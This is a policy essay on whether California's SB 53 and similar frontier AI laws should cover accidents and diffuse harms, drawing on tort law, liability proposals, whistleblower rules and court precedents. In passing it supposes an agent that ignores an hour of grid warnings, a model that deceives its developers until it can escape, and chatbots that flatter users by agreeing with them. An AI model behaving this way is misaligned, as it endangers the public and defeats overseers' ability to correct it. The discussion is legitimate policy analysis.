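Deaths in a blackout matter as much as deaths in a nerve agent attack, so a public safety law needs a reason to cover only the attack. A fairly good reason is that a terrorist looks for gaps in a model's safeguards, tries again after failing and wants as many deaths as possible, while nobody steers an accident towards the worst outcome. This justifies stricter duties for weapons, but it doesn't justify exempting an accident that kills 55 people, because the severity threshold already excludes small accidents. An error in a popular model can also spread in a way that human errors usually don't. A flawed model could overload several grids in the same heatwave, whereas a tired controller would overload only one.

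Developers also have a lot of control over how reliable their models are. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of a second model bill, argues that frontier developers have exclusive control over their models' design. The utility could test the agent on a simulated grid but could not retrain it, and may never learn how often the agent ignored warnings in the developer's own tests.

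Developers already have a commercial reason to make models reliable, because customers pay for reliability. Few customers pay extra for a model that refuses to help terrorists, so a law is needed more there. But customers may still accept risks that fall on other people. A utility that saves $20 million a year on staff by using an agent may accept a small risk of a blackout that the people in its area would not, since they are the ones who could die in the heat.

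Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, published in 2023. The framework covered devastation "directly caused by an AI model" and traced the risk to two sources, misuse and autonomy. She argued that this misses disasters in which AI is only a contributing cause, and those in which several models, each harmless by itself, cause the harm together. SB 53 handles contributing causes better because it requires only a material contribution. But its three categories come from the same two sources, with weapons under misuse and the other two categories mostly under autonomy. Neither source covers a model that makes a mistake while people are using it as intended.

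Kasirzadeh admits that predicting long causal chains is enormously complex, and a law that required such predictions would mostly produce guesswork. This is a much bigger problem for her larger examples, such as an AI arms race that leads to war, than for power grid failures, which engineers already simulate. However, a legislature that adds grid failures to the list has already foreseen them. Only a catch-all would cover failures that nobody has thought of, and a catch-all suits incident reports better than testing.

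### Why they might not

Sector regulators already deal with many of these accidents. American grid operators must follow reliability standards, and federal safety rules require chemical plant owners to analyse their plants' hazards. A second set of plans, written by an AI company with no experience of running a chemical plant, might add little besides paperwork.

But these rules bind the operators, who see only what happens at their own sites. Suppose a model tends to underestimate heat, and this causes a fire at a refinery, an overloaded line at a utility and a burn in a hospital. A different regulator investigates each accident, and perhaps none of them asks about the model. Only the developer has a good chance of noticing the pattern, and no sector regulator has a clear power to make the developer look for it. An AI law could fill this gap without copying the sector rules. Under the European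 Commission's code, for example, providers should consider the software that customers may build a model into, but only "as reasonably foreseeable", and their effort should be proportionate to the risk.

The more serious objection is that the customer often has more control than the developer. The engineer at the chemical plant knew her reactor and could have checked the answer. The utility chose to leave its agent unsupervised. If the law makes the developer responsible for planning against such accidents, customers may become less careful.

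Legislators could divide the duties between developers and their customers, though. SB 53 already requires every frontier developer to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer could state that nobody should let its model run a grid unsupervised, and legislators could then limit the developer's duty to uses it permits or can foresee. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a similar division of liability in their AI LEAD Act. According to Mondaq, developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn, and customers could face claims for misuse or unauthorised changes. A customer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent.

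The strict-liability model bill handles this less well, because its exemption for customers applies even to a utility that ignored the developer's instructions. Its rules for dividing damages among developers are more careful. If one company trained the base model and another modified it, a victim can collect full damages from either, and the companies then split the payment according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that publishes its model's weights stays liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, even if a stranger modified the model.

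The third difficulty is proving causation. A chat log may show exactly how a model helped someone work on a pathogen, but after an industrial plant explodes, investigators may find a corroded valve, a missed inspection and a wrong answer from a model, and disagree for years about which mattered most. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that a plaintiff has to connect the developer's actions to the model's behaviour and then to her injury, often with several other companies involved along the way.

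This is a good objection to making developers pay for every accident, but a poor one to making them plan for accidents and report them. A developer can test how a model handles overheating reactors without proving that it will eventually cause an explosion, and it can report an explosion while saying that the cause is uncertain. Misuse raises difficult causal questions too. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts tend not to hold a defendant liable if a criminal's misuse of its product was unforeseeable, and some have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable.

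### Leaving accidents to the courts

Critics of a longer list can also say that tort law already covers accidents, whatever their cause and however many people they kill. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, including people it has no contract with. The families of people who died in the blackout could therefore already sue the developer. The California legislature seems to have relied on this to some extent, since it wrote in SB 53's findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

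Tort law can also adapt to new kinds of failure without having to predict them, because a court judges each case on its facts. But it moves slowly, since a final judgment can take years or even decades, and most good claims settle before a court makes any new law. The law professor Kevin Frazier has argued that relying on existing tort law is premature while the norms for AI are still developing. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) replies to him in defence of liability. Frazier's point is a reason to develop norms faster. Courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so a law that made developers publish how they test for accidents would also give courts something to measure them against.

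The families might have more trouble proving that the developer was negligent. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares a developer to a driver who hits somebody with a large car. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, a court would probably ask whether the developer did the usual tests, but would seldom ask whether it was reasonable to release such a poorly understood model. If the usual tests are inadequate, a developer can do them all and owe nothing. Weil therefore favors strict liability, which the model bill would impose.

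In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model prevents ten blackouts for every one it causes. A court applying negligence law could consider the ten when deciding how much care was reasonable, but a strictly liable developer would pay for the one and collect nothing for preventing most of the others. Weil answers that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the liability. That works when customers get most of the benefit, but less well for a power grid, where much of the benefit goes to people who never buy anything from the developer.

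Ramakrishnan wants courts to change negligence law in a way that would help with accidents. Under his "malfunction doctrine", borrowed from product liability, the families could get their case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model did either of two things:

- It behaved much as a person does when committing a crime or an intentional wrong.
- It clearly fell short of the safe performance that people could legitimately expect.

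SB 53's list of crimes covers some of the conduct in the first item but nothing like the second. An agent that ignores an hour of warnings would probably meet the second, and a model that gives an engineer a dangerous heating rate might too. The doctrine would also help with the problem that the developer holds most of the evidence, while still letting the developer defend itself by showing that it was careful. This seems a better compromise than strict liability for accidents in which the customer played a large part, but courts have not yet adopted it for AI.

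Product liability is less certain to help than its supporters suggest. Lanphear (2025), a lawyer who follows technology cases, describes a majority rule that electronic data is not a "product" under strict liability. The AI LEAD Act would overturn that rule nationally. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would do so state by state, by declaring frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. Until such a law passes, families may first have to argue that a model is a product. Even an AI liability bill may leave errors out. A New York proposal, A8833, seems to excuse a "capabilities failure" that would not amount to negligence or intentional harm, judging by the summary on BillTrack50.

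Very large accidents raise the further problem that a developer can lose no more than it has. If it is worth $50 billion, a $60 billion disaster and a $600 billion disaster cost it the same, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the larger one in particular. Weil proposes to deal with this through punitive damages. When a small accident shows that a much larger one was possible, the developer would pay for the larger risk as well. If there are usually *n* small accidents for every catastrophe, each should carry 1/*n* of the catastrophe's cost. Since the developer can pay at most $50 billion each time, this can account for a catastrophe costing up to *n* times $50 billion:

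- With 1,000 small accidents per catastrophe, the limit is $50 trillion.
- With 10, it is $500 billion.

This suggests that tort law suits ordinary accidents better than some of the dangers on SB 53's list. An agent that overloads a power grid has probably made smaller mistakes earlier, and somebody may have sued over one, but a model that deceives its developers until it can escape may give no warning. Critics who would leave accidents to the courts therefore have a reasonable argument, and it is stronger than the claim that accidents matter less.

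But the early mistakes help only if someone discovers them, and liability can discourage that. Ramakrishnan worries that developers who expect lawsuits will avoid investigating and disclosing new risks, because their research could become evidence against them. Society depends on those developers to discover the risks, so he calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He defends negligence law but concludes that governments urgently need rules that apply before any harm occurs, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers look for risks properly.

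A narrow safety law also weakens the lawsuits that are supposed to cover its gaps. If a developer breaks a statute, a court may treat the breach as strong evidence of negligence, but only if the statute was meant to prevent that sort of harm. If a developer ignored its own framework before a bioweapon attack, victims could use that breach against it in court. But after the blackout, the developer could argue that SB 53 was never meant to prevent grid failures.

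Legislators could leave compensation to the courts and still add a fourth cause to SB 53's list, such as a serious error by a frontier model that is running or advising on critical infrastructure or a hazardous plant. With the present threshold of more than 50 casualties, the addition would cover the grid and chemical plant examples but not those of the patients or the share prices. Developers would have to test for such errors and report disasters that resulted from them, and could be fined if they broke their own plans. They would not automatically owe anything to the victims, so the disputes over strict liability and customers' mistakes need not delay the change. The main burden would be extra testing, but developers would not have to plan for every bug in their customers' software, because the new cause would be limited to critical infrastructure and hazardous plants.

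## Harms spread over many people and years

Adding serious errors to SB 53's list would still leave out the harm to the 5,000 patients and the fall in share prices. Both are diffuse harms, but investigators could count the patients and question one company about them, whereas nobody could say which trading agent caused the fall. People use "diffuse" for at least four kinds of harm, which differ in how easy they are to measure or trace to a developer.

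### Four kinds of diffuse harm

A single model can cause many separate injuries, each far below a severity threshold, by giving faulty medical advice or writing faulty computer code, for example. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by the legal scholar Kolt, describes research which found that code-writing tools were more likely to produce bugs when the programmer's own code already contained some. A popular tool could therefore put similar weaknesses into thousands of programs. Such harms are fairly easy to measure, because a developer can estimate how often its model makes a dangerous mistake and multiply that by how often people use it. They are also the easiest to trace. One widow may never prove that a chatbot misled her husband, but an investigator who finds the same wrong answer in thousands of logs has good evidence against the model.

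Harms are harder to trace when people misuse many different models, as they do to make AI-generated intimate images. In a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% of respondents reported being victims of such images. The true share may be higher, since people often don't learn that the images exist, or lower, if some respondents mistook ordinary photo editing for AI. Legislators can learn from such a survey that a harm is common, but not which developers' models made the images, because the victims rarely know.

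Several models can also cause harm together that none would have caused alone. Kasirzadeh warns that an attacker might combine models that developers have each shown to be safe, and that automation in many industries might add up to a catastrophe even if no single system is dangerous. Even when the total harm is easy to measure, as with the $2 trillion fall in share prices, it is hard to divide between developers. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. If ten companies' trading agents each sell because the other nine are selling, prices would probably have fallen without any one of them, so each developer can argue that its agent made no difference.

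Judges have sometimes allowed claims despite this problem. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women injured by a drug claim from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, even though they could not tell which company had made the drug that injured them. But those companies had all sold the same drug, while AI models differ, and one developer's agents may have been much quicker to overreact than another's.

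AI can also wear down institutions, trust and the quality of public information. Kolt gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on YouTube and TikTok, which companies train to get as many clicks as possible. An algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by gradually changing what they like until their choices are easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may push users towards extremes even though nobody intended it. Chatbots could have a similar effect by agreeing with their users. In research that Kolt cites, more powerful models did this more often.

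This damage is sometimes visible in one place. The programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and there were too many to check. The damage is very hard to measure across a whole country. Pollsters can ask whether people trust elections or the news, but wars, scandals and recessions also affect the answers, and there is no similar country without AI to use as a comparison. Tracing the damage to a developer is harder still. Once people have heard a lot about fakes, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one, even if no model has produced a fake of that politician. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as the "liar's dividend".

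Job losses and other economic effects raise a different problem, because it is unclear how much of them a safety law should count as harm. Economists can partly measure these effects by comparing employment in jobs where AI does much of the work with employment in similar jobs where it does little, although interest rates or trade may affect the two groups differently. A particular loss can be simple to trace, for example when a company closes a call centre and buys a chatbot from one developer. The workers lose their wages, but the company's customers may get cheaper or faster service. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the worst case may in some ways also be the best, because a system that could replace most workers could also make everyone much richer. Whether it did would depend largely on taxes, benefits and training, which developers don't control.

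### Why developers do little to prevent them

Kolt uses the example of code-writing tools to make the economic case for regulation. A programmer who uses a bad tool produces worse software, but the people who later use that software suffer most. They didn't choose the tool and have little recourse against its developer. As with carbon emissions, the company that causes the harm bears only a fraction of it.

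Lawsuits don't do much to correct this. The developer can argue that the programmer should have checked the code. If a flaw costs ten million people $40 each, the total is $400 million, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $40. American courts let people combine small claims in a class action, though only if the claims are similar enough. If the flaw is in software that much of the economy uses, the damage may be more than any company or insurer could pay. Customers don't correct the problem either, because many programmers can't judge how secure the tool's code is and so won't pay more for a safer tool.

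Kolt adds that developers may not know how to build a safer tool even if customers wanted one. This slightly weakens the case for liability, because developers can't adopt a technique that doesn't exist, even under threat of damages. The threat might still persuade them to restrict tools they can't make safe.

The argument applies to medical advice as well as code, but it is less convincing for lost jobs. Most inventions that save labour put somebody out of work, and governments seldom make the inventor pay for it.

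Governments also have weak incentives to prevent slow harms. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts risks by complexity and urgency. A financial crash is complex but urgent, so governments have a strong reason to cooperate. When a harm is complex and slow, such as lasting bias or the decline of reliable information, governments and companies can each wait for somebody else to pay for prevention. This supports writing a duty into law before the harm becomes obvious, though it also helps explain why legislators rarely do.

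SB 53's single-incident rule excludes most diffuse harms, which is another reason to consider a change. The statute does cover a developer that is only one contributor to a disaster, but each developer assesses only its own models, so nobody has to study how those models interact with a competitor's. Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators to predict such interactions but warns that the results may not carry over to the real world.

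Kolt notes another gap in laws that count only harm to individuals. Canada's draft AI act, for instance, defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. If voters stop believing any election result, their country has been seriously harmed, but perhaps not in a way that fits this definition.

### Thresholds, causes and focus

Opponents of including diffuse harms can fairly ask where the threshold would be. A threshold of fifty deaths is arbitrary, but a coroner can count deaths. There is no comparable number for trust in elections. The EU code's early list included loss of trust in the media, but the drafters dropped it. Kasirzadeh argues that if even a casualty threshold isn't properly justified, companies could press for a higher number so that their own systems count as low-risk. They would have much more room to do this with an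 index of public trust.

Discrimination has the opposite problem, because there are too many ways to measure it. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and many of them are incompatible. For example, a lending model can estimate the risk of default equally accurately for two groups but refuse a larger share of the reliable borrowers in one of them. Legislators would have to choose a definition before they could set a numerical threshold. By contrast, officials could count deaths and injuries from a single model over a year instead of a day.

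Weak causation makes it hard to plan for these harms as well as to sue over them. A developer can test how often its model agrees with a user who is wrong, but not what ten years of such conversations will do to a democracy. If a law required developers to predict that effect, they would have to guess. Even when a chatbot gives one person false medical information, people can disagree about who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The Institute for Law & AI lists four candidates: the developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the company that offered it to the public could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

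Maldonado worries more about focus, and wants frontier laws to concentrate on models whose capabilities create exceptional risks. She warns against "turning the frontier category into a catch-all". Few people understand both a company's models and the dangers of nerve agents. If the law also requires them to cover a dozen other subjects, they will probably spend less time on the worst one.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reject the idea that people must choose between present harms and future catastrophes. They think concern about each builds support for regulating the other, so voters who care about discrimination and voters who fear extinction could support the same law. They may be right about politics. But unlike public concern, the working hours of a safety team or a small regulator such as the EU's AI Office are limited. This is a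 good reason for laws to impose lighter duties for diffuse harms than for weapons, but a weaker reason to impose none, because a developer could hire other people to count medical errors.

### The speech problem

Much of the false or misleading material that might wear down trust is legal to publish, because the First Amendment protects much misleading speech, especially about politics. According to the Institute for Law & AI, more than half the states have banned deceptive AI-generated campaign media or required disclaimers on it, but federal courts have blocked such laws in Hawaii and California.

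California's AB 2839 let people sue over "materially deceptive" AI-generated election content, though satirists could still post deepfakes if they labelled them. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and others challenged the law, and in August 2025 Judge Mendez (2025) ruled in their favour in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The judge found that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025). A state that restricts speech because of its content generally has to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) explains that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but that California had not chosen the least restrictive way to do it.

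Mendez also struck down AB 2655, a related law on large online platforms. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* notes that he relied on federal rules for platforms and gave no opinion on the free speech arguments. The decision therefore shows little about what the First Amendment allows. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

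A ruling in Montana adds to the difficulty. The state bans deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election, and officials had received complaints, since dismissed, about mailers that depicted candidates holding pride flags. In September 2026, federal judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against a former legislator and his political committee. She declined to block it for everyone, so Montana can still try to enforce it against other people. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that she pointed in part to the law's exceptions for satire and parody. Drafters need such exceptions to avoid restricting jokes that the Constitution protects, but the exceptions require officials to treat some political messages better than others.

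Frontier laws could avoid some of this trouble because they regulate how companies develop models, not what people publish. A legislature could require a developer to test how persuasive its model is or how readily it flatters users and to report the results. But Mendez objected that AB 2839 both censored and compelled speech. And in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report test results is probably legally safer, because the developer would report facts and would not have to define misinformation.

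The Institute for Law & AI warns that strict rules about content could also make models refuse sensitive subjects and so become less useful for teaching and research. But these objections apply mostly to regulating misleading material. The First Amendment is much less of an obstacle to counting medical errors, biased loan refusals or lost jobs.

### What separate laws cover in 2026

Maldonado would leave discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data to other laws. She names rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California and amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act, which "attach to how people use a system" and not to how developers build it. Legislators could add cross-references between those laws and the frontier statutes where appropriate. The Institute for Law & AI also thinks that lawmakers will probably need many AI laws instead of one. They have certainly been busy,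 since states introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. But the laws they have passed cover the four kinds of diffuse harm very unevenly:

| Kind of harm | What separate laws cover | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Many injuries from one model | Discrimination, breaches of privacy, intimate deepfakes and some harm to chatbot users | Plain errors in advice or code |
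| Several models together | Some harms in supervised markets such as finance | Interactions between models in other fields |
| Erosion of institutions, information or trust | Election deepfakes, where courts allow it | Flattery, unreliable answers and slow loss of trust |
| Economic effects | Biased hiring and copies of artists' voices | Most job losses |

Separate laws work best where legislators have already decided that something is wrong. Nearly every state prohibits intimate deepfakes, and a federal law requires platforms to remove them once a victim gives notice. Privacy law can even address very small injuries. The facial recognition company Clearview AI collected billions of photos from the internet, and a lawsuit against it under privacy laws in Illinois and several other states ended in a $50 million settlement. The Illinois law doesn't require people to prove that losing their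 data cost them money, which removes one of the main obstacles Kolt describes.

Laws on discrimination by AI are newer and less certain. Colorado's legislature passed one in May 2024 and later delayed its provisions until at least June 2026. Illinois's law on AI in hiring applies to employers, who can't easily notice a bias they share because they use the same model. States have also begun to pass laws on psychological harm from chatbots, and Utah's HB 286 would have addressed such harm to children. Chatbot companies often control the data that regulators need, such as how long users spend on the app.

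None of these laws covers the harm to the 5,000 patients well. The chatbot was wrong for people of every kind, but it didn't discriminate, reveal anyone's secrets or encourage self-harm. Families could sue for negligence, and federal health regulators might act if the company had marketed the chatbot as a medical device, but the laws Maldonado lists don't require the developer to count the deaths.

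These laws also mostly don't cover harm that several models cause together. Financial regulators could investigate the fall in share prices because they already supervise trading. If the agents instead belonged to hundreds of freight companies and together left a city without food deliveries for a week, it isn't clear who would have to study how the agents had affected one another.

Election deepfake laws cover only a small part of the erosion of trust, even where courts uphold them. Montana's law applies to images of candidates in the last two months of a campaign, so it does not cover a popular chatbot that agrees all year with whatever its users say.

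Employment law deals mostly with hiring and offers little protection when a job disappears. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI copies of their voices, but the Institute for Law & AI calls it an early and narrow attempt. Many states have only recently set up advisory groups on AI's economic effects. The federal WARN Act requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but not to tell the government whether AI replaced the workers. The gap in protection against job loss is large, but it seems to be one for labour and tax law to fill, because a developer's safety plan would do little for workers whose employer no longer needs them.

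The gaps support part of Arbel and colleagues' argument against relying on separate laws. They say that passing a law for each risk could be slow and costly, could leave "obvious gaps" and would miss harms that nobody had foreseen. They would keep targeted laws but add what they call systemic regulation, which means regulating AI as a technology from the research stage onwards, with government approval of new systems before release. Such approval might catch a model that often gives dangerous medical advice. It would do much less about lost jobs or declining trust, because these depend on what millions of people do with the model afterwards. The gaps therefore support collecting information about AI's effects more than they support licensing every new model.

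### Reporting, totals and funds

Legislators could require that information without making developers liable for what it shows. Kolt suggests that officials or their contractors could monitor the most advanced systems, developers could audit their own systems and report the findings, and the law could protect and perhaps pay engineers who disclose large-scale risks. He is responding to David Collingridge's dilemma, which is that nobody can predict a new technology's effects while it is still easy to control, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to control.

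A state could impose a reporting duty early because it would require little work from developers. Each year, a developer could send the state the number of credible injury reports, the rate of dangerous errors in its model's medical and engineering answers, and how often the model agrees with false statements. The developer would not have to judge how these problems affect society. But a developer that looks less carefully for problems would report better figures, so an outside auditor would need to check how it collected them.

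Adding up harm over a period would help with injuries from one model. The Future of Life Institute's 12-month rule does this for liability, but it leaves each victim to find the others. For reporting, the developer could add up the harm, because it has most of the records. But a total can mislead on its own. A chatbot that kills 5,000 people in a billion answers makes a fatal mistake once in 200,000 answers. One that kills 50 people in a million answers has a total a hundred times smaller, but it makes a fatal mistake once in 20,000 answers, which is ten times as often. Developers should therefore report both the total and the rate.

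Another option is to let a regulator add new kinds of harm. The European Commission can already amend the EU's compute threshold without new legislation, as Maldonado notes, but that changes which models the Act covers, not which harms. LawAI's proposal for California would let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of reportable incident. A similar power could work for diffuse harms if the statute specified what evidence the office needs, such as a published injury count above a set number. Limiting the power to reporting would be wise, because officials who could also add duties backed by large fines would be deciding questions about political speech and the labour market that most voters expect legislators to decide.

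Victims could also get compensation without proving who was at fault. Tran examines the no-fault funds that international organisations set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines, including people in countries with weak courts. AI developers could pay into a similar fund according to how much people use their models. But companies build AI models mainly for profit, whereas vaccines protect the public, so if a government guaranteed the fund, taxpayers might bear the losses while shareholders kept the gains. One compromise could be to follow a 1957 American act that made nuclear reactor operators buy private insurance first and used a federal guarantee only for damage beyond that.

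A fund would suit the patients' families, who could point to a specific death and answer, although somebody would still have to decide whether the answer caused the death. It could not compensate a country for losing trust in its elections. Unemployment insurance already works like such a fund for people who lose their jobs, and the officials who run it don't need to know which developer's model replaced the worker.

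## What else shrinks when the list of harms is short

Almost every duty in SB 53 depends on the phrase "catastrophic risk", so a harm that legislators leave off the list is also left out of several other parts of the law. Suppose an engineer at a large AI company tests how its new model reads industrial sensors and finds that it accepts an impossible reading about once in 500 tries. Forty water utilities are about to install the model. This is the same flaw as in the water case, but it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

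### One definition, followed through SB 53

The company's safety framework doesn't have to mention her finding, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. When the company releases the model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but not of her tests. It must also publish the restrictions on the model's use, and that duty doesn't depend on the list of harms, so a cautious company could still warn utilities there.

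SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the text on AGORA. If the company falsely advertised that its model never misreads a sensor, that ban would not apply, because the claim is not about catastrophic risk. California's general laws against false advertising might still apply.

The summaries of internal use have the same gap. Suppose the company also uses the model to write software that controls pumps. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary if its staff assess whether the model could escape their control, but not if they assess how often the model makes dangerous mistakes in the pump software.

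As a result, the state learns little about whether the list is too short. From 2027 the emergency office must report to the legislature every year on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Legislators will look to these reports for signs that the law needs changing, but developers and their employees will mostly have reported harms already on the list.

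### An employee whose warning falls outside the law

Suppose the engineer warns the attorney general about the sensors and the company fires her. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but the list of harms limits the protection in two ways:

- Her job. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company could argue that she checks accuracy, which is a different job.
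- Her warning. She needs reasonable cause to believe that it reveals either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A misread sensor is not on the list, and the company broke no rule by failing to plan for one.

She wouldn't necessarily lose the protection because of an honest mistake. She could still meet the second condition if she had reasonably but wrongly thought that the model was evading its developer's control.

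A colleague who tests whether the model helps people make nerve agents would be much better protected if he warned about it. If he showed that his warning contributed to his dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. A large developer must also give him an anonymous internal channel for such warnings, update him monthly on its investigation, and generally pass the warnings to its directors every quarter.

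The engineer could instead rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a general whistleblower law that SB 53 leaves in place. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. But a short list of harms weakens this protection too, because fewer dangerous practices are illegal.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) similarly criticizes a federal proposal that would protect only people who report violations of federal law. Bullock argues that legal work on frontier models could create serious dangers the government ought to know about. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

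The whistleblower protections may be the easiest part of SB 53 to widen. The company would only have to refrain from punishing the engineer, not run more tests or write more plans. Few bugs pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, which should ease any worry companies have that employees will take every dispute over a bug to the authorities.

### Do companies plan only for the listed harms?

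Companies' published frameworks concentrate on roughly the dangers that SB 53 lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The frameworks tended to focus on categories the companies had chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified yet.

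SB 53 can't have caused most of this, because the companies published these frameworks after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul, and Newsom didn't sign the law until September 2025. The frameworks probably had some influence on the law, since the legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" them. Companies and legislators may also have taken their categories from the same experts. The categories don't match exactly, since a company's cyber category usually includes help for human hackers, while SB 53's covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision.

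The evidence of a law's influence is better in Europe, where the November 2025 framework on METR's website follows the EU code too closely to be a coincidence.

SB 53 may not have made the frameworks narrow, but it gives companies little reason to widen them. A company that added a chapter on accidents would take on work its competitors could avoid, and might be fined if it broke a promise in that chapter. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to explain material changes within 30 days, but that rule may not protect a chapter on harms outside the law's definition.

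The study measured written promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. It also came too early to show how companies responded once SB 53 took effect. A repeat study would be more informative, particularly if it compared what the same company publishes for California and for the EU.

### How courts read lists

A sign that allows buses and taxis to use a lane implies that private cars must keep out. Courts often read statutes the same way, assuming that legislators who name some things mean to exclude others. This assumption makes sense only if the legislators had the excluded thing in mind. With SB 53 they clearly did, since they removed the July version's references to testing for malfunctions and to serious or violent felonies. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, but a judge would still have good reason not to add sensor errors to the list.

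A catch-all clause doesn't always solve this, because courts tend to read it in light of the items before it. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), prosecutors had charged a man who entered the Capitol during the riot of January 6, 2021. The statute they used first covers people who destroy, alter or hide documents and other objects to keep them out of an official proceeding. It then covers anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" a proceeding. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that those words cover only people who impair the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding, such as documents. Taken alone, the words seem to cover a riot that stops Congress from counting votes, and the dissenters thought Congress intended them to be that broad.

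An older case, *Begay v. United States* (2008), is closer to the problem of accidents. It concerned a federal law that gave longer sentences to people with several earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover drunk driving, even though it obviously presents such a risk, because the listed crimes typically involve purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct. The same reasoning could exclude a blackout caused by a model's mistake from a catch-all clause like SB 1047's.

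Seven years later, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down that part of the sentencing law as too vague. The provision had required judges to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and estimate how risky it was. Imagining a human in a model's place raises a similar problem. An AI law with civil fines would be less likely to be struck down, because courts accept more vagueness in rules for businesses than in rules that send people to prison. Drafters can also guide the courts. SB 1047 required "comparable" severity, which suggested that the size of the harm mattered more than its cause. Adding "whether or not anyone intended the harm" would have removed most of the remaining doubt.

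Broad laws can also be replaced before any court interprets them. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, and both the Justice Department and the AI company xAI sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since legislators had already delayed the original law. Still, SB 53 has a practical advantage over both Colorado's original law and SB 1047 because it is in force.

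### What happens if Congress adopts a short list

Federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states from regulating a subject, even where there is no conflict. Lawyers call both pre-emption.

A short federal list would not normally stop states from covering other harms. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued a manufacturer under state law after a boat's propeller killed his wife. The Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards, but the Supreme Court let him sue because a decision not to regulate did not by itself prevent states from acting. The greater danger is a federal law that lists few harms and also bars states from regulating frontier models more generally. States could then be unable to require a plan for accidents, and no federal law would require one.

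SB 53 avoids this problem in how it treats California's cities. It overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025, but only those about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 wouldn't stop a city from requiring developers to plan for accidents at its water plant.

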